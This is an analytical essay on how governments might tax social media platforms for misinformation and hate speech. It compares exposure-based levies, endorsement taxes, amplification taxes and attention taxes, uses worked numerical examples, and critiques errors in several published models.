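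The government still has to consider harm when it picks the target. Removing the last thousand views to meet the target cost a platform $3, which was worthwhile only if those views would have done at least $3 of damage. If a missed vaccination costs others $200, a view would have to lower the chance of vaccination by at least 1.5 in 100,000 on average. A government can use this calculation to check its target, but the available evidence would let it reject only extreme targets.

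Kazemi and Mihalcea, citing Gilbert Metcalf and David Weisbach's work on carbon taxes, claim that targets and damage estimates lead to similar tax rates in practice. This is more likely to be true for carbon, because climate scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of emissions causes and governments can choose their targets accordingly, while a target for misinformation would depend more on politics.

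Adjusting the rate also takes time, while the supply of falsehoods can change in a week. An epidemic might double the number of false posts, and the rate would then rise even for platforms that had changed nothing. A company as large as Meta could influence the rate through its own results. If the government set a tougher target every time platforms met the last one, Meta would have a reason to hold back improvements it could easily make.

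Kazemi and Mihalcea would count only viral misinformation, meaning stories that pass some threshold of engagement. They argue that fringe falsehoods do less damage and that fact-checking can give them publicity. A threshold would make monitoring cheaper, but could miss a rumour that spreads through thousands of small posts.

Belgroun and colleagues describe another substitute for measuring harm, which is to charge a platform in proportion to the revenue it earns from an extra unit of users' time. Revenue is much easier to measure than harm, but the platform would pay more for an hour of harmless videos that sold a lot of advertising than for an hour of dangerous ones that sold little.

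### A tax or a limit

A government with a target could also limit the number of false views directly, and could let platforms trade their allowances so that those able to reduce false views most cheaply made most of the reductions. If the government knew what removing false views would cost, a tax and a limit could produce the same result. Without that knowledge, a tax fixes the price but leaves the number of false views uncertain, and a limit does the reverse.

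In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a wrongly set tax does more damage than a wrongly set limit. His test compares how steeply the harm per view rises as more false views remain with how steeply the platform's cost rises as it removes more of them. A limit is better if the harm rises more steeply, and a tax is better if the cost does.

In an invented example, the government expects a platform's cost of removing false views to start at zero and rise by $1 per thousand with each million removed. The government wants 3 million views removed, so it can either limit false views or tax them at $3 per thousand. Removal then costs $1 per thousand more than expected. Under the tax, the platform stops after removing 2 million, while the limit still forces it to remove 3 million.

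| Harm per thousand views | Best number to remove | Loss to society from the tax | Loss to society from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $3 | 2 million | $0 | $500 |
| $3 if 3 million are gone, and $4 more for each extra million left | 2.8 million | $1,600 | $100 |

Weitzman's formula gives the same differences. The average advantage of a tax over a limit is

σ²(k − h) / 2k²

where k is the slope of the platform's cost, h is the slope of the harm, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about the cost. In the first row, k = 1 and h = 0, so the tax is better by $500. In the second, h = 4 and the limit is better by $1,500.

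The formula contains no term for uncertainty about the level of harm. If the government thinks a thousand views do $3 of damage when they actually do $30, it will set a tax too low or a limit too loose. The resulting loss is the same on average under either policy, as long as errors about harm are unrelated to errors about cost. The poor evidence on the effect of a view is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer a limit to a tax.

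Many economists favour a carbon tax because the damage depends on the total built up over decades, so one year's emissions barely change the harm done by the next tonne. False beliefs about vaccines probably also build up slowly, which is a reason to use a tax in ordinary times. But the harm can rise steeply when an outbreak is close, or in the last days of a tight election. In Solferino's model, strong amplification can create two stable levels of hate speech, so a temporary surge might move a platform from the lower level to the higher. A temporary limit, similar to the emergency ranking measures Meta used around the 2020 election, would suit these situations better.

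### Different rates for different topics

A single rate for all falsehoods can remove the wrong posts even if it equals the average damage. Suppose half of all views of false posts are of vaccine posts, which do $4 of damage per thousand views, and half are of celebrity gossip, which does none. If the vaccine posts earn a platform $3 more per thousand views than honest posts would, and the gossip earns $1 more, a tax at the average of $2 removes the gossip and leaves the vaccine posts. Separate rates of $4 and zero would remove the vaccine posts, which do more damage than they earn in extra revenue, and leave the harmless gossip.

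The rate is easiest to set for health misinformation, because governments count vaccinations and know roughly what treating a disease costs. Even there, the correct rate would depend on the disease and the place, since a missed measles vaccination matters more in a town on the edge of an outbreak. For elections, nobody has an accepted figure for what it costs other people when a falsehood changes one vote, and the answer would depend on which candidate they preferred. A government that wanted to tax election falsehoods would have to base the rate on a chosen target instead of an estimate of harm.

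Separate rates for different topics also create disputes over which category a post falls into. A false claim that a minister profited from a vaccine contract could count as health, politics or finance, and the platform would argue for whichever had the lowest rate. More seriously, a government could discourage posts on a topic that embarrassed it by raising the rate, without banning them. A few broad categories, with rates set by an independent body well before any election, would make this harder, but they would tax some harmless posts too much and some dangerous ones too little.

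## Taxing measured exposure to false content

A government has to count the views of false posts to turn a rate per view into a tax bill. Kazemi and Mihalcea would start from stories that fact-checkers have already found false and add up how far each spread. Popa-Wyatt would have auditors examine a sample of everything a platform shows and estimate how much of it is harmful.

### The two designs

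Kazemi and Mihalcea would tax only viral stories, meaning those above their engagement threshold. Platforms would report the engagement figures, which they already calculate for their own purposes, so Kazemi and Mihalcea call this "a matter of record keeping".

The proposal leaves the threshold open, and its details affect what platforms would do. Suppose the government sets it at 100,000 views and charges $2 per thousand. If a story that reaches the threshold owes tax on all its views, the 100,000th view costs the platform $200, so the platform will try hard to stop the story just short of it. If only the views above the threshold are taxed, the tax rises gradually from zero, but a platform still pays nothing for a thousand rumours with 90,000 views each.

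Popa-Wyatt's Digital Harm Levy depends on the Harmful Content Exposure Rate (HCER), the share of a platform's impressions that are of harmful content. In the version set out in *Why the under-16 social media ban needs a price tag* (Popa-Wyatt, 2026), the British communications regulator Ofcom would define the harm categories and independent auditors would calculate the rate from anonymised platform data. Once the audit standards were ready, platforms would report their rates for twelve months without paying the levy. The government would then collect it through the Digital Services Tax, which TaxWatch's *Under threat* (2025) describes as a 2 per cent charge on the largest online companies' revenue from UK users.

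Popa-Wyatt's *Response to Ofcom Consultation* gives an example of how the levy, which it calls the Harmful Content Tax, might work. The tax rate on advertising revenue would be 50 times the HCER, so a platform with an HCER of 0.1 per cent would pay 5 per cent of its advertising revenue, and one with an HCER of 1 per cent would pay 50 per cent. An average rate of 10 per cent would raise about £2.7 billion a year, based on British advertising spending in 2023.

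It is not clear that the levy would cover misinformation. The response to Ofcom includes misinformation, along with hate speech. The 2026 article leaves the categories to Ofcom and mentions only "informational distortion" among the harms to adults. Popa-Wyatt and Deshmukh give intimate images shared without consent, dangerous challenges and violence as examples of harmful content, but not falsehoods.

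A levy based on Ofcom's present duties would usually miss a false claim about vaccines in an adult's feed, unless somebody added a category. The Online Safety Act deals with illegal content and content harmful to children, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2024), and such a claim is rarely either. The minister, Baroness Jones, had been asked whether the government would assess Popa-Wyatt's idea. She listed the fines that Ofcom can already impose and made no commitment.

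### From a sample to a bill

No auditor could check every impression, but YouTube already estimates something similar to the HCER from a sample. Its Violative View Rate is the share of views on videos that break its rules. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that the company measures views as well as removal speed because a video that stays up for a day and gets 100 views may matter less than one that reaches thousands of people within hours.

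Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to review the method. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how software scores each video for how likely it is to break the rules. YouTube divides views into five groups, four based on this score and one for videos not yet scored. It draws a random sample of views from each group, and trained reviewers judge whether the videos break the rules. YouTube then combines the results, weighting each group by its share of all views. Barnett's example uses invented views and a sample of 4,000, close to the number YouTube samples each day.

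| Group | Share of all views | Share of the group that breaks the rules | Views sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

Overall, 0.2 per cent of these views break the rules, so a simple random sample of 4,000 would contain only about eight of them. The resulting estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. Sampling the riskier groups more heavily reduces this to 0.054 points. The software's scores affect only which views reviewers check, so inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

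One day's estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31 per cent, which is too wide for a tax bill. Over a quarter, the daily errors largely cancel out. YouTube's published rate for the first quarter of 2021 was 0.18 per cent, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points.

Suppose auditors used this method on a platform with 100 billion impressions a month and found that 0.2 per cent of them, or 200 million, were of false posts. At $2 per thousand, the invented rate from the vaccine example, the platform would owe $400,000. The margin of error after a month of sampling would be about $39,000 either way.

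The audit would be affordable, though not cheap. Most posts make no factual claim and take seconds to judge. If the average post took two minutes, checking 4,000 a day would take about 17 full-time reviewers. At $5,000 a month each, they would cost $85,000 a month, about a fifth of the tax.

If the platform halved its false impressions, it would save $200,000 a month in tax but would have to fill 100 million places in people's feeds with other content. If the false posts earned $1 more per thousand impressions than their replacements, it would lose $100,000 of revenue and still gain overall. If they earned $5 more, it would lose $500,000, so paying the tax would be cheaper. The platform would also have to find the false posts, and $200,000 would pay for only 40 moderators at the auditors' wage. A company might therefore adjust its ranking weights in response to a tax at this rate, but the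 tax it saved would not pay for much human checking.

### Taxing a share or a count

The $400,000 bill depends on the number of false impressions. The HCER is a share, so a platform can halve it without removing any false posts by doubling its total impressions with harmless content. It might add holiday photographs to the feed or cut long videos into short clips. The table shows what happens to the example platform if it starts with $200 million a month in advertising revenue.

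| | At first | Twice the impressions, same revenue | Twice the impressions, twice the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| False impressions | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| HCER | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tax of $2 per thousand false impressions | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Tax on revenue at 50 times the HCER | $20 million | $10 million | $20 million |

Under Popa-Wyatt's formula, harmless filler that halves the tax rate also halves the bill if it brings in no advertising revenue. If the filler earns as much as everything else on the platform, revenue doubles and the bill stays the same. The formula is therefore most vulnerable to cheap filler that carries few ads. A tax on the number of false impressions doesn't have this weakness, and it needs only one more figure from the platform, its total impressions.

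Popa-Wyatt's formula can also be written as a charge per false impression. If a platform has F false impressions out of N, and advertising revenue R, it pays

50 × (F/N) × R = F × 50 × (R/N)

so each false impression costs it 50 times what an average impression earns. In the example, an average thousand impressions earn $2, and the charge is $100 per thousand false ones. A platform that earned half as much per impression would pay half as much for showing the same false post to the same number of people, although the harm would be no smaller. Popa-Wyatt offers the coefficient of 50 only as an illustration, but any coefficient would have this effect.

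The response to Ofcom also suggests setting the tax rate in bands. If one band ran from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, a platform that cut its HCER from 0.19 to 0.11 per cent would still pay the same rate, while one whose HCER fell from 0.101 to 0.099 per cent would pay a lower rate. The second change is smaller than the margin of error in YouTube's quarterly figures, so chance could determine which rate a platform pays.

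A tax of either kind also needs a legal definition of an impression. YouTube's measure counts a view however briefly someone watches, according to Barnett. In March 2025 YouTube changed how it counts views of short videos in parts of the service, although Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* states that this did not affect its transparency figures. A platform taxed on the share of its impressions that are of false content would want to count every brief glimpse of a harmless post, while one taxed on the number of such impressions would prefer a strict definition that excluded as many of them as possible.

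### Deciding what is false

The margins of error above account only for sampling error. Google acknowledges that YouTube's published margins exclude reviewers' mistakes. These mistakes can matter much more than sampling error because false posts are rare, so even a tiny error rate among accurate posts produces many wrong labels.

Suppose reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the false impressions in the example but also mark 0.1 per cent of honest ones as false. They will report a false share of 0.26 per cent, and the bill will be $520,000, with 38 per cent of it for honest posts. If they instead mark 1 per cent of honest impressions as false, the bill will be $2.3 million, with 86 per cent of it for honest posts.

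Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If m is the measured share, s the proportion of false posts that reviewers recognise and f the proportion of honest posts they wrongly mark, the true share is

h = (m − f) / (s − f)

This gives the correct answer of 0.2 per cent when m is 0.26 per cent, s is 80 per cent and f is 0.1 per cent. But auditors would have to know f very precisely. If they took f to be 0.1 per cent when it was really 0.15, their corrected bill would still be about 30 per cent too high. They could estimate f by giving reviewers tens of thousands of posts whose accuracy was already known.

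This correction assumes that every post has a right answer. Careful reviewers will disagree about some claims, and a platform will owe more if it happens to get the stricter reviewers. *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content*, by Resnick, Wu and Park, examines measures that simulate users' searches and report the proportion of harmful results. It considers whether such a measure is accurate, whether it gives consistent results, and whether a platform could manipulate it without changing what real users see. Accuracy includes being able to compare platforms, such as X and YouTube, or countries, such as Poland and Slovakia. A tax on several companies would depend on such comparisons.

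The government could tax platforms only for posts that nearly all reviewers call false. This would make the tax easier to defend in court, but it would exempt stories that are literally accurate but misleading. Such stories caused most of the estimated harm in the study of vaccine headlines on Facebook.

The Violative View Rate, which YouTube already publishes, would also be an unsuitable tax base, because it measures views of videos that break the company's own rules. A platform taxed on this rate could lower its bill by loosening its rules to permit more misinformation. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that the rate rose slightly because YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in 2025.

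A platform could also lower its tax by reclassifying content. YouTube leaves spam out of the rate, and in 2025 it began to classify some channel closures for deceptive practices as spam instead of misinformation. If it did the same with videos under a tax, their views would not be taxed. A regulator could require its own categories, but auditors would then have to label posts from scratch. In a report under the EU's code on disinformation, YouTube says that the manipulation tactics listed there do not each correspond to one of its rules.

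Barnett's review also falls short of the audit a tax would need. Barnett endorsed the sampling method, but had no access to YouTube's data or code and did not assess YouTube's content reviewers. The review's conclusion mistakenly gives the rate as about 0.01 per cent, which is the margin of error, instead of the estimated 0.18 per cent. A tax bill based on the wrong figure would be one-eighteenth of the correct amount.

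### Fact-checkers, community notes and AI

Kazemi and Mihalcea's design needs fewer labels, since fact-checkers look only at stories that are spreading. Until 2025, Meta's American fact-checking programme produced much of what such a tax would require. According to Poynter (2025), Meta flagged possible misinformation using signals such as how fast a post was spreading and how people responded to it. Fact-checking organisations then chose claims to investigate. If they rated a post false or misleading, Meta showed it to fewer people, according to PolitiFact, one of the organisations. The ratings would still have left a large gap, because Meta exempted politicians' speech from fact-checking.

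In the United States, Meta replaced this programme with Community Notes, which users write and which appear only if people who usually disagree rate them as helpful. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, reports that 1.4 million contributors had produced about 50,000 notes in a year and a half. In the European Union, where fact-checking continued, Meta labelled 49.34 million pieces of content in 2025. Mündges thinks the numbers differ mainly because Meta's software copies a fact-check to every matching post, while each copy of a post needs its own note, though the EU is also a larger market.

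Notes also go to different posts from the ones fact-checkers debunk. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that only 3.0 per cent of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025 had a note, compared with 20.5 per cent of such posts on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many American posts on a given day as it did with fact-checkers. That may well be true, but a tax on posts with notes would still have missed 97 per cent of the Instagram posts that AFP debunked.

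Those percentages count posts, and a few notes on very popular posts could cover a lot of views. More than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026, according to Mündges. Notes usually appear after a viral post has received most of its views, but a tax could charge for those earlier views once a note appeared. Protecting notes from manipulation under a tax seems harder. Partisans can already block an accurate note by refusing to rate it as helpful, and the company that would owe the tax also writes the rules for publishing notes.

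Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has urged it to keep professional fact-checking as well (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

AI could do some of the labelling, as it already does on X. Mündges cites the publication Indicator's finding that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. An auditor with AI could label millions of impressions a day instead of 4,000, which would almost eliminate sampling error. But if the AI wrongly marked 1 per cent of honest posts as false, labelling more posts would not make the tax bill any less inflated. It would be safer to use AI to choose which posts people should check, as YouTube does with its scoring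 software.

### Effort that a regulator cannot see

A government could avoid counting false posts by penalising platforms for disasters, or for doing too little to prevent them. Khan and Wright examine both options using a principal-agent model, in which a regulator (the principal) wants a platform (the agent) to make an effort that the regulator can't observe directly.

The platform chooses an effort e, which costs it c(e) in moderation and lost advertising. A harmful event, such as a riot, happens with probability h(e) and costs society D. More effort makes the event less likely, by smaller and smaller amounts, but never rules it out. The best effort minimises the total cost:

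h(e) × D + c(e)

The figures below are invented, with D at $100 million.

| Effort | Cost to the platform | Chance of a riot in a year | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Low | $1 million | 6% | $6 million | $7 million |
| Medium | $3 million | 3.5% | $3.5 million | $6.5 million |
| High | $6 million | 2.5% | $2.5 million | $8.5 million |

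Medium effort is best for society, but a platform that pays for none of the harm will make no effort. A regulator watching for riots could take decades to find out which level of effort the platform had chosen, because the probability of a year without a riot is 96.5 per cent with medium effort and 90 per cent with none.

If the regulator fined the platform $100 million after every riot, the platform's expected cost would equal the last column, and it would choose medium effort. The regulator would need to know only D. Khan and Wright doubt that this would work for disinformation, because people carry out the riot and it is hard to prove that a particular platform caused it.

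The regulator could instead set a standard and audit the platform. If audits happen with probability r, the platform fails one with probability P(e), and the fine is F, its expected cost is

c(e) + r × P(e) × F

A platform that meets the standard cannot fail it, so P(e) is zero and further effort only costs money. A larger fine therefore can't make the platform do more than the standard requires. Even a standard that demands medium effort weakens as people who spread disinformation learn to get around it. To keep the platform at medium effort, the regulator would have to overreact to a riot, which in the table means demanding high effort.

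Khan and Wright also consider a regulator that has the platform's data, can detect disinformation as well as the platform can, and knows how much harm it does. Even this regulator may need to know the platform's costs to set the right standard. If medium effort cost $4 million instead of $3 million, low effort would be best, and the regulator couldn't learn this from anything about the riots.

A tax on exposure avoids that last problem, because the platform knows its own costs and can compare them with the tax. In effect, the platform would pay $3.5 million a year for the risk, at medium effort, instead of $100 million after a rare riot. But the tax works only if the count of false impressions rises and falls with the danger. Only platforms have the data to measure this well, so Khan and Wright mention a cruder scheme, in which the regulator asks a platform what moderation costs it and bases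 the tax on the answer. Much of that cost is lost engagement, so this would amount to a tax on engagement in general, and the platform might lie about the cost to reduce the tax.

### How platforms would respond

A platform could respond most easily by moving suspect posts down the feed. Popa-Wyatt also suggests slowing the spread of posts that draw strong early engagement and adding small obstacles to features that capture attention. None of these measures requires deleting posts. If demotion cuts a false post's audience by 80 per cent, it cuts the tax on that post by 80 per cent too. Meta used to demote posts that fact-checkers rated false, but according to Mündges it does not demote posts that receive a Community Note. A tax on exposure would give Meta a reason to demote those posts as well.

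The platform has to act before it knows how an auditor would label a post, so the tax will also affect honest posts. The expected tax on a post is the tax rate times the probability that the post will be judged false. At $2 per thousand impressions, a post with a 5 per cent chance of being judged false costs the platform 10 cents per thousand, which it will probably ignore. At $100 per thousand, the charge implied by Popa-Wyatt's formula in the example, the same post costs $5 per thousand. The platform would drop it even if it earned $4 more per thousand than its replacement, although 19 out of 20 such posts would be honest. A high rate therefore discourages platforms from showing some lawful posts even when the law requires no removals.

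A platform might also stop looking for falsehoods. Under Kazemi and Mihalcea's design, every fact-check adds to the bill, so a platform would have good reason to end its support for fact-checkers. Random sampling by outside auditors is better because the bill doesn't depend on what the platform has found. But auditors would still rely on the company for a complete record of impressions. If the platform in the worked example left half its false impressions out of the record, it would save $200,000 a month. If it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million for each month of cheating to remove the expected gain.

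If the government used results from the twelve-month pilot to set a reduction target, platforms would benefit from high measured exposure to false content during the pilot, because the target would be easier to meet. The government could avoid this by fixing the tax rate before the pilot began.

Some false content might move to encrypted messaging services such as WhatsApp, which cannot read users' messages. Kazemi and Mihalcea suggest using tiplines, to which people can forward doubtful messages for checking. In a case study of India's 2019 general election, tiplines uncovered a significant portion of the misinformation that later went viral in public WhatsApp groups. Tiplines are useful to fact-checkers but can't be used to calculate a tax, because people choose what to forward and nobody knows how many others saw it.

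Popa-Wyatt reports that attention began to shift to messaging apps and AI companions after Australia's social media ban for under-16s. A tax would probably cause less movement than a ban, because users could keep their accounts and their feeds would look mostly the same. People who wanted the demoted posts would have the strongest reason to leave. A rumour may well reach fewer people in private chats, because it spreads only as far as people forward it and no recommender system shows it to strangers.

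## Taxing engagement, amplification or attention instead

A tax on views of false posts needs someone to decide which posts are false, and even rare mistakes about honest posts can distort the tax bill. Some economists and computer scientists would instead tax the endorsements that posts collect, the strength of a platform's amplification, or the time people spend on the app.

### A tax on endorsements

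Germano and colleagues propose charging a platform a fixed amount, τ, for every like, share or similar endorsement. They write the platform's profit as

Π(η; τ) = ENG(η) − τ · H(η)

where ENG is total engagement, H is the number of endorsements, and η is the extra weight the ranking gives to an endorsement. In their model, a high η pushes political news away from the truth because people with extreme views endorse more. The platform's best choice of η satisfies the first-order condition

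dENG/dη − τ · dH/dη = 0

A higher tax τ makes each increase in η more expensive for the platform. Germano and colleagues conclude that the platform will therefore choose a lower η, which will reduce misinformation and polarisation. They see the tax as a way to correct the platform's incentives rather than a "sin tax" on users. The government wouldn't have to ban likes, dictate the algorithm or measure misinformation.

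The conclusion doesn't follow from the model as they define it. Engagement is the sum of clicks and endorsements, and each user clicks on exactly one item. The ranking changes which items people click on but not how many, so N users always produce N clicks. Profit is therefore

Π = N + (1 − τ) · H(η)

and the first-order condition reduces to

(1 − τ) · dH/dη = 0

Endorsements always rise with η, so this holds only if τ = 1, when the platform doesn't care which η it uses. It still wants η as high as possible at any lower tax, and wants η to be zero at any higher one. The table uses invented endorsement figures for 1,000 users.

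| Weight η | Endorsements | Profit, no tax | Profit, τ = 0.5 | Profit, τ = 0.9 | Profit, τ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,050 | 1,010 | 990 |
| 10 | 140 | 1,140 | 1,070 | 1,014 | 986 |
| 100 | 150 | 1,150 | 1,075 | 1,015 | 985 |

A tax of 0.9 takes most of what the platform gains from a high weight, but the highest weight is still the most profitable. Similarly, Germano and colleagues prove that engagement on an untaxed platform keeps rising with η, so there is no finite best value for a small tax to reduce.

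A rate above 1 would still greatly reduce harm to users in the model. Germano and colleagues measure this harm by multiplying misinformation by polarisation. In their simulations of political news, the product is about 10.1 when η is 100 and 4.3 when η is zero. But the threshold of 1 is what an endorsement is worth to the platform, which a regulator would find hard to estimate, and a rate slightly below it would only raise money. Companies probably value endorsements differently, so a rising tax might make them switch one at a time, and the average weight across the industry would fall gradually.

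Above the threshold, the platform would make even more profit by removing its like and share buttons (1,000 instead of 990 in the table). A real platform would hesitate to do this, because it uses likes and shares to predict what people want to see.

### Restoring a gradual response

The platform would respond gradually if a high η had some other cost that grew with it. Germano and colleagues mention one in a footnote: advertisers may dislike misinformation and polarisation. If C(η) is the advertising revenue lost, the condition becomes

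(1 − τ) · dH/dη = dC/dη

Suppose the platform in the table loses 8 at a weight of 10 and 15 at a weight of 100. It will then choose a weight of 100 if the tax is below 0.3, 10 if the tax is between 0.3 and 0.8, and zero if the tax is above 0.8. Users could have the same effect as advertisers if a feed full of extreme posts made moderate people read less.

The government could also design the tax to produce a gradual response. If it charged 0.5 for each of the first 140 endorsements per thousand users and 1.5 for each one after that, the platform in the table would settle on a weight of 10. Raising or lowering the 140-endorsement threshold would move the platform to a different weight.

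Another option is to tax η itself. Each increase in η adds fewer endorsements than the last, so a platform that paid for every unit would stop once the next unit cost more than it earned. This would require access to the ranking code, which X publishes. The tax would also have to apply to the ratio between weights. Li and Gao prove that only the proportions between weights matter in rankings that add up weighted predictions, as X's does, so doubling every weight would leave the order of posts unchanged.

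### Rates by topic and type of engagement

Taxing all endorsements would do harm on subjects where endorsements improve the ranking, such as hotel reviews. In Germano and colleagues' simulations of such subjects, the product of misinformation and polarisation is 2.2 when η is 100 and 4.3 when η is zero. A tax that more than halved the harm in political news would nearly double it on these subjects. Germano and colleagues therefore see no need to tax non-political information, and suggest a tax aimed at political or health-related posts.

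The government would then have to sort posts by subject. That is usually easier than deciding whether they are true, but the subjects that should be taxed can change. A tax on health posts would have been a mistake in the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when likes and shares helped spread practical advice, but it might have been justified a year later.

A tax on political endorsements alone would also give a platform a reason to use a separate weight for politics. If the platform used one weight for all topics, and politics supplied a tenth of the extra endorsements that a higher weight produced, the tax would have to exceed 10 before the platform lowered the weight. With separate weights, a tax just above 1 would be enough to make it lower the political weight, and hotel reviews would be unaffected.

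Germano and colleagues also suggest higher rates for the kinds of engagement most concentrated among people with extreme views. Some of the data needed to identify them already exist. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) describes a Facebook dataset that counts the likes, shares, comments and five emoji reactions on each link, and sorts American users into five groups from most liberal to most conservative. A regulator could use it to see which buttons people at the two ends press most. But Facebook works out users' political leanings itself, so the company would supply the figures used to set its own tax.

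Li and Gao found that low-credibility posts get less of their engagement from replies, which suggests taxing likes and reposts more heavily than replies. This might not work, because changing the weights on different kinds of engagement did little to reduce exposure to those posts in their simulations. However, their main test halved the weight on replies, whereas such a tax would encourage X to lower the weights on likes and reposts. A flat tax on all endorsements would give X little reason to adopt the change that did work, which was requiring a minimum level of predicted replies and quotes.

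### Personalisation and other ways around the tax

Germano and colleagues warn that a platform might respond by personalising its rankings more, which in their model increases polarisation but hardly affects misinformation. They suggest that governments may need to regulate personalisation together with the weight that rankings give to endorsements.

This response doesn't occur in the model, where personalisation raises engagement only by raising the number of endorsements, since the number of clicks is fixed. The platform already personalises as much as it can below the threshold, and it would stop above the threshold because personalisation adds to the tax bill. The danger is greater on a real platform, where a personalised feed can keep people reading for longer. The company would pay no tax on that extra time and could use it to replace what it lost by lowering η.

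X could also rank posts by signals the tax didn't cover. If the law taxed likes and reposts but not copied links, X could put even more weight on copied links, which already count for far more than likes. It could also rely more on how long people look at a post, which would favour shocking falsehoods that held people's attention even if nobody endorsed them. A broad legal definition of an endorsement would close some of these gaps, but it could hardly cover looking at a post.

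Germano and colleagues mention an indirect version of the tax, which would limit the advertising a platform could sell around posts that spread very widely. A platform would find this harder to avoid by changing its buttons, but it would also be penalised for spreading accurate posts, such as flood warnings.

### A tax on amplification

Solferino's 2026 model concerns hate speech, not misinformation, but the incentive it describes is similar. Hate speech spreads like an infection. The population consists of people who are susceptible to it (S), people whom education or media literacy protects (V), active spreaders (I), former spreaders (R) and victims (H). The platform chooses how strongly its algorithm amplifies hateful posts, γ, and this raises the rate at which hate speech passes from one person to another:

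β(γ) = β₀(1 + φγ)

β₀ is the rate without amplification, and φ is the strength of the algorithm's effect. The platform's profit from hate speech is

π = aI(P₀ + γ) − (b/2)γ² − τγ

Here a is revenue per unit of engagement, P₀ is the engagement that hateful posts would get without amplification, b determines the engineering and reputational costs of amplifying them, and τ is the tax per unit of amplification.

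In this Stackelberg game, the government first announces the tax. The platform then chooses γ, knowing that more amplification will create more spreaders and therefore more revenue. The government anticipates this choice and sets the tax to minimise the cost of spreaders and victims, plus the economic distortion from the tax, minus the revenue it raises.

Solferino solves the game with a computer and finds that the best tax ends amplification altogether.

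| | No tax | Tax of 0.122 |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, γ | 0.429 | 0 |
| Spreaders | 7.9% of people | 0.4% |
| Victims | 1.5% of people | 0.1% |

Solferino says this tax is not punitive because the platform still makes a profit. But with these figures, the profit formula gives 0.055 without the tax and 0.002 with it, a fall of more than 96 per cent. The government also collects nothing, because there is no amplification left to tax.

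### Errors in the amplification model

The reported fall in hate speech is unreliable because the printed equations don't keep the population constant. People only move between the five groups, so the changes in the groups should add up to zero. They add up to

θI + γ₁VI − δV

The term θI represents new victims, who join the harmed group without leaving any other. γ₁VI represents protected people who recover from spreading hate speech but are not subtracted from the spreaders. δV represents people who lose their protection but are not added to another group. With the values reported for the untaxed platform, the population would grow by about 0.6 per cent a day.

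Those values also fail Solferino's own test for a stable level of hate speech. At that level of amplification, susceptible and protected people must together make up 35 per cent of the population, but the reported shares add up to 84 per cent.

The equations can be repaired in more than one way. People who lose their protection can return to the susceptible group, and victims can come from that group. The remaining mismatch, γ₁VI, can then be either deleted or subtracted from the spreaders. With Solferino's parameter values, these two versions give very different results.

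| Treatment of γ₁VI | Spreaders when γ = 0.429 | Spreaders when γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| Subtracted from spreaders | 2.0% | 0% |

Ending amplification therefore reduces the number of spreaders by 23 per cent in one version and eliminates them in the other, whereas Solferino reports a fall of about 95 per cent. Solferino's robustness tests change the parameters by up to 20 per cent but keep the same equations, so they could not have revealed the problem.

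Solferino's claim that strong amplification creates two stable levels of hate speech is also doubtful. It contradicts the paper's earlier proof that hate speech can persist at only one level for any given amplification, and the version of the model without γ₁VI has only one such level. This weakens the argument that a temporary surge could trap a platform at a high level of hate speech.

There is a smaller mistake in the platform's first-order condition. Differentiating the profit formula gives

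aI + a(P₀ + γ) · dI/dγ − bγ − τ = 0

but the printed condition has aγ where this has a(P₀ + γ). It omits the extra revenue from baseline engagement when amplification creates more spreaders. P₀ is 0.5 and the untaxed platform's γ is 0.429, so the missing term is larger than the one Solferino includes. Anyone who used the printed condition would underestimate how much the platform gains from amplification. The omission needn't have affected the reported results, because Solferino calculated profit directly for many values of γ and picked the highest.

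Solferino's tax would also be hard to collect. The government would need internal data to measure γ, which Solferino hopes researchers could get under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Solferino suggests taxing the amount of hate speech a platform removes or the engagement on flagged posts instead. A tax on removals would give the platform a reason to remove less. Both alternatives would require someone to identify hate speech, and so would measuring how strongly the algorithm amplifies it.

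A tax on the amplification of every post would avoid the need to judge which posts are misinformation. But the amount owed would depend on the baseline feed used to measure amplification, and platforms would also pay tax on the extra reach of accurate posts.

### A tax on attention

Belgroun and colleagues would tax platforms for capturing people's attention, which they regard as a commons, like a fishing ground. An hour spent on one app cannot be spent on anything else, and it is hard to stop companies from competing for that hour with notifications and other tricks. Each company therefore takes as much attention as it can, without considering what is left for sleep, work or family.

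In their diagram of the market, platforms supply attention and advertisers buy it. The correct tax is the gap between what one more unit of attention costs society and what it costs the platform to capture, measured at the level that is best for society:

T = SMC − PMC

If an extra hour of attention cost society 10 cents in total and the platform 4 cents, the tax would be 6 cents. Advertisers would pay more for attention and buy less of it. Their share of the tax would depend on how readily they and the platforms responded to price changes.

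Belgroun and colleagues accept that the harm is difficult to value, so they also consider a simpler formula from 2022 by Carnovale and Ramirez. For each user i who spends time xᵢ on the platform, the charge is

- 0 if xᵢ is below a threshold x̄;
- f(xᵢ − x̄) if it is above, where f rises with the extra time.

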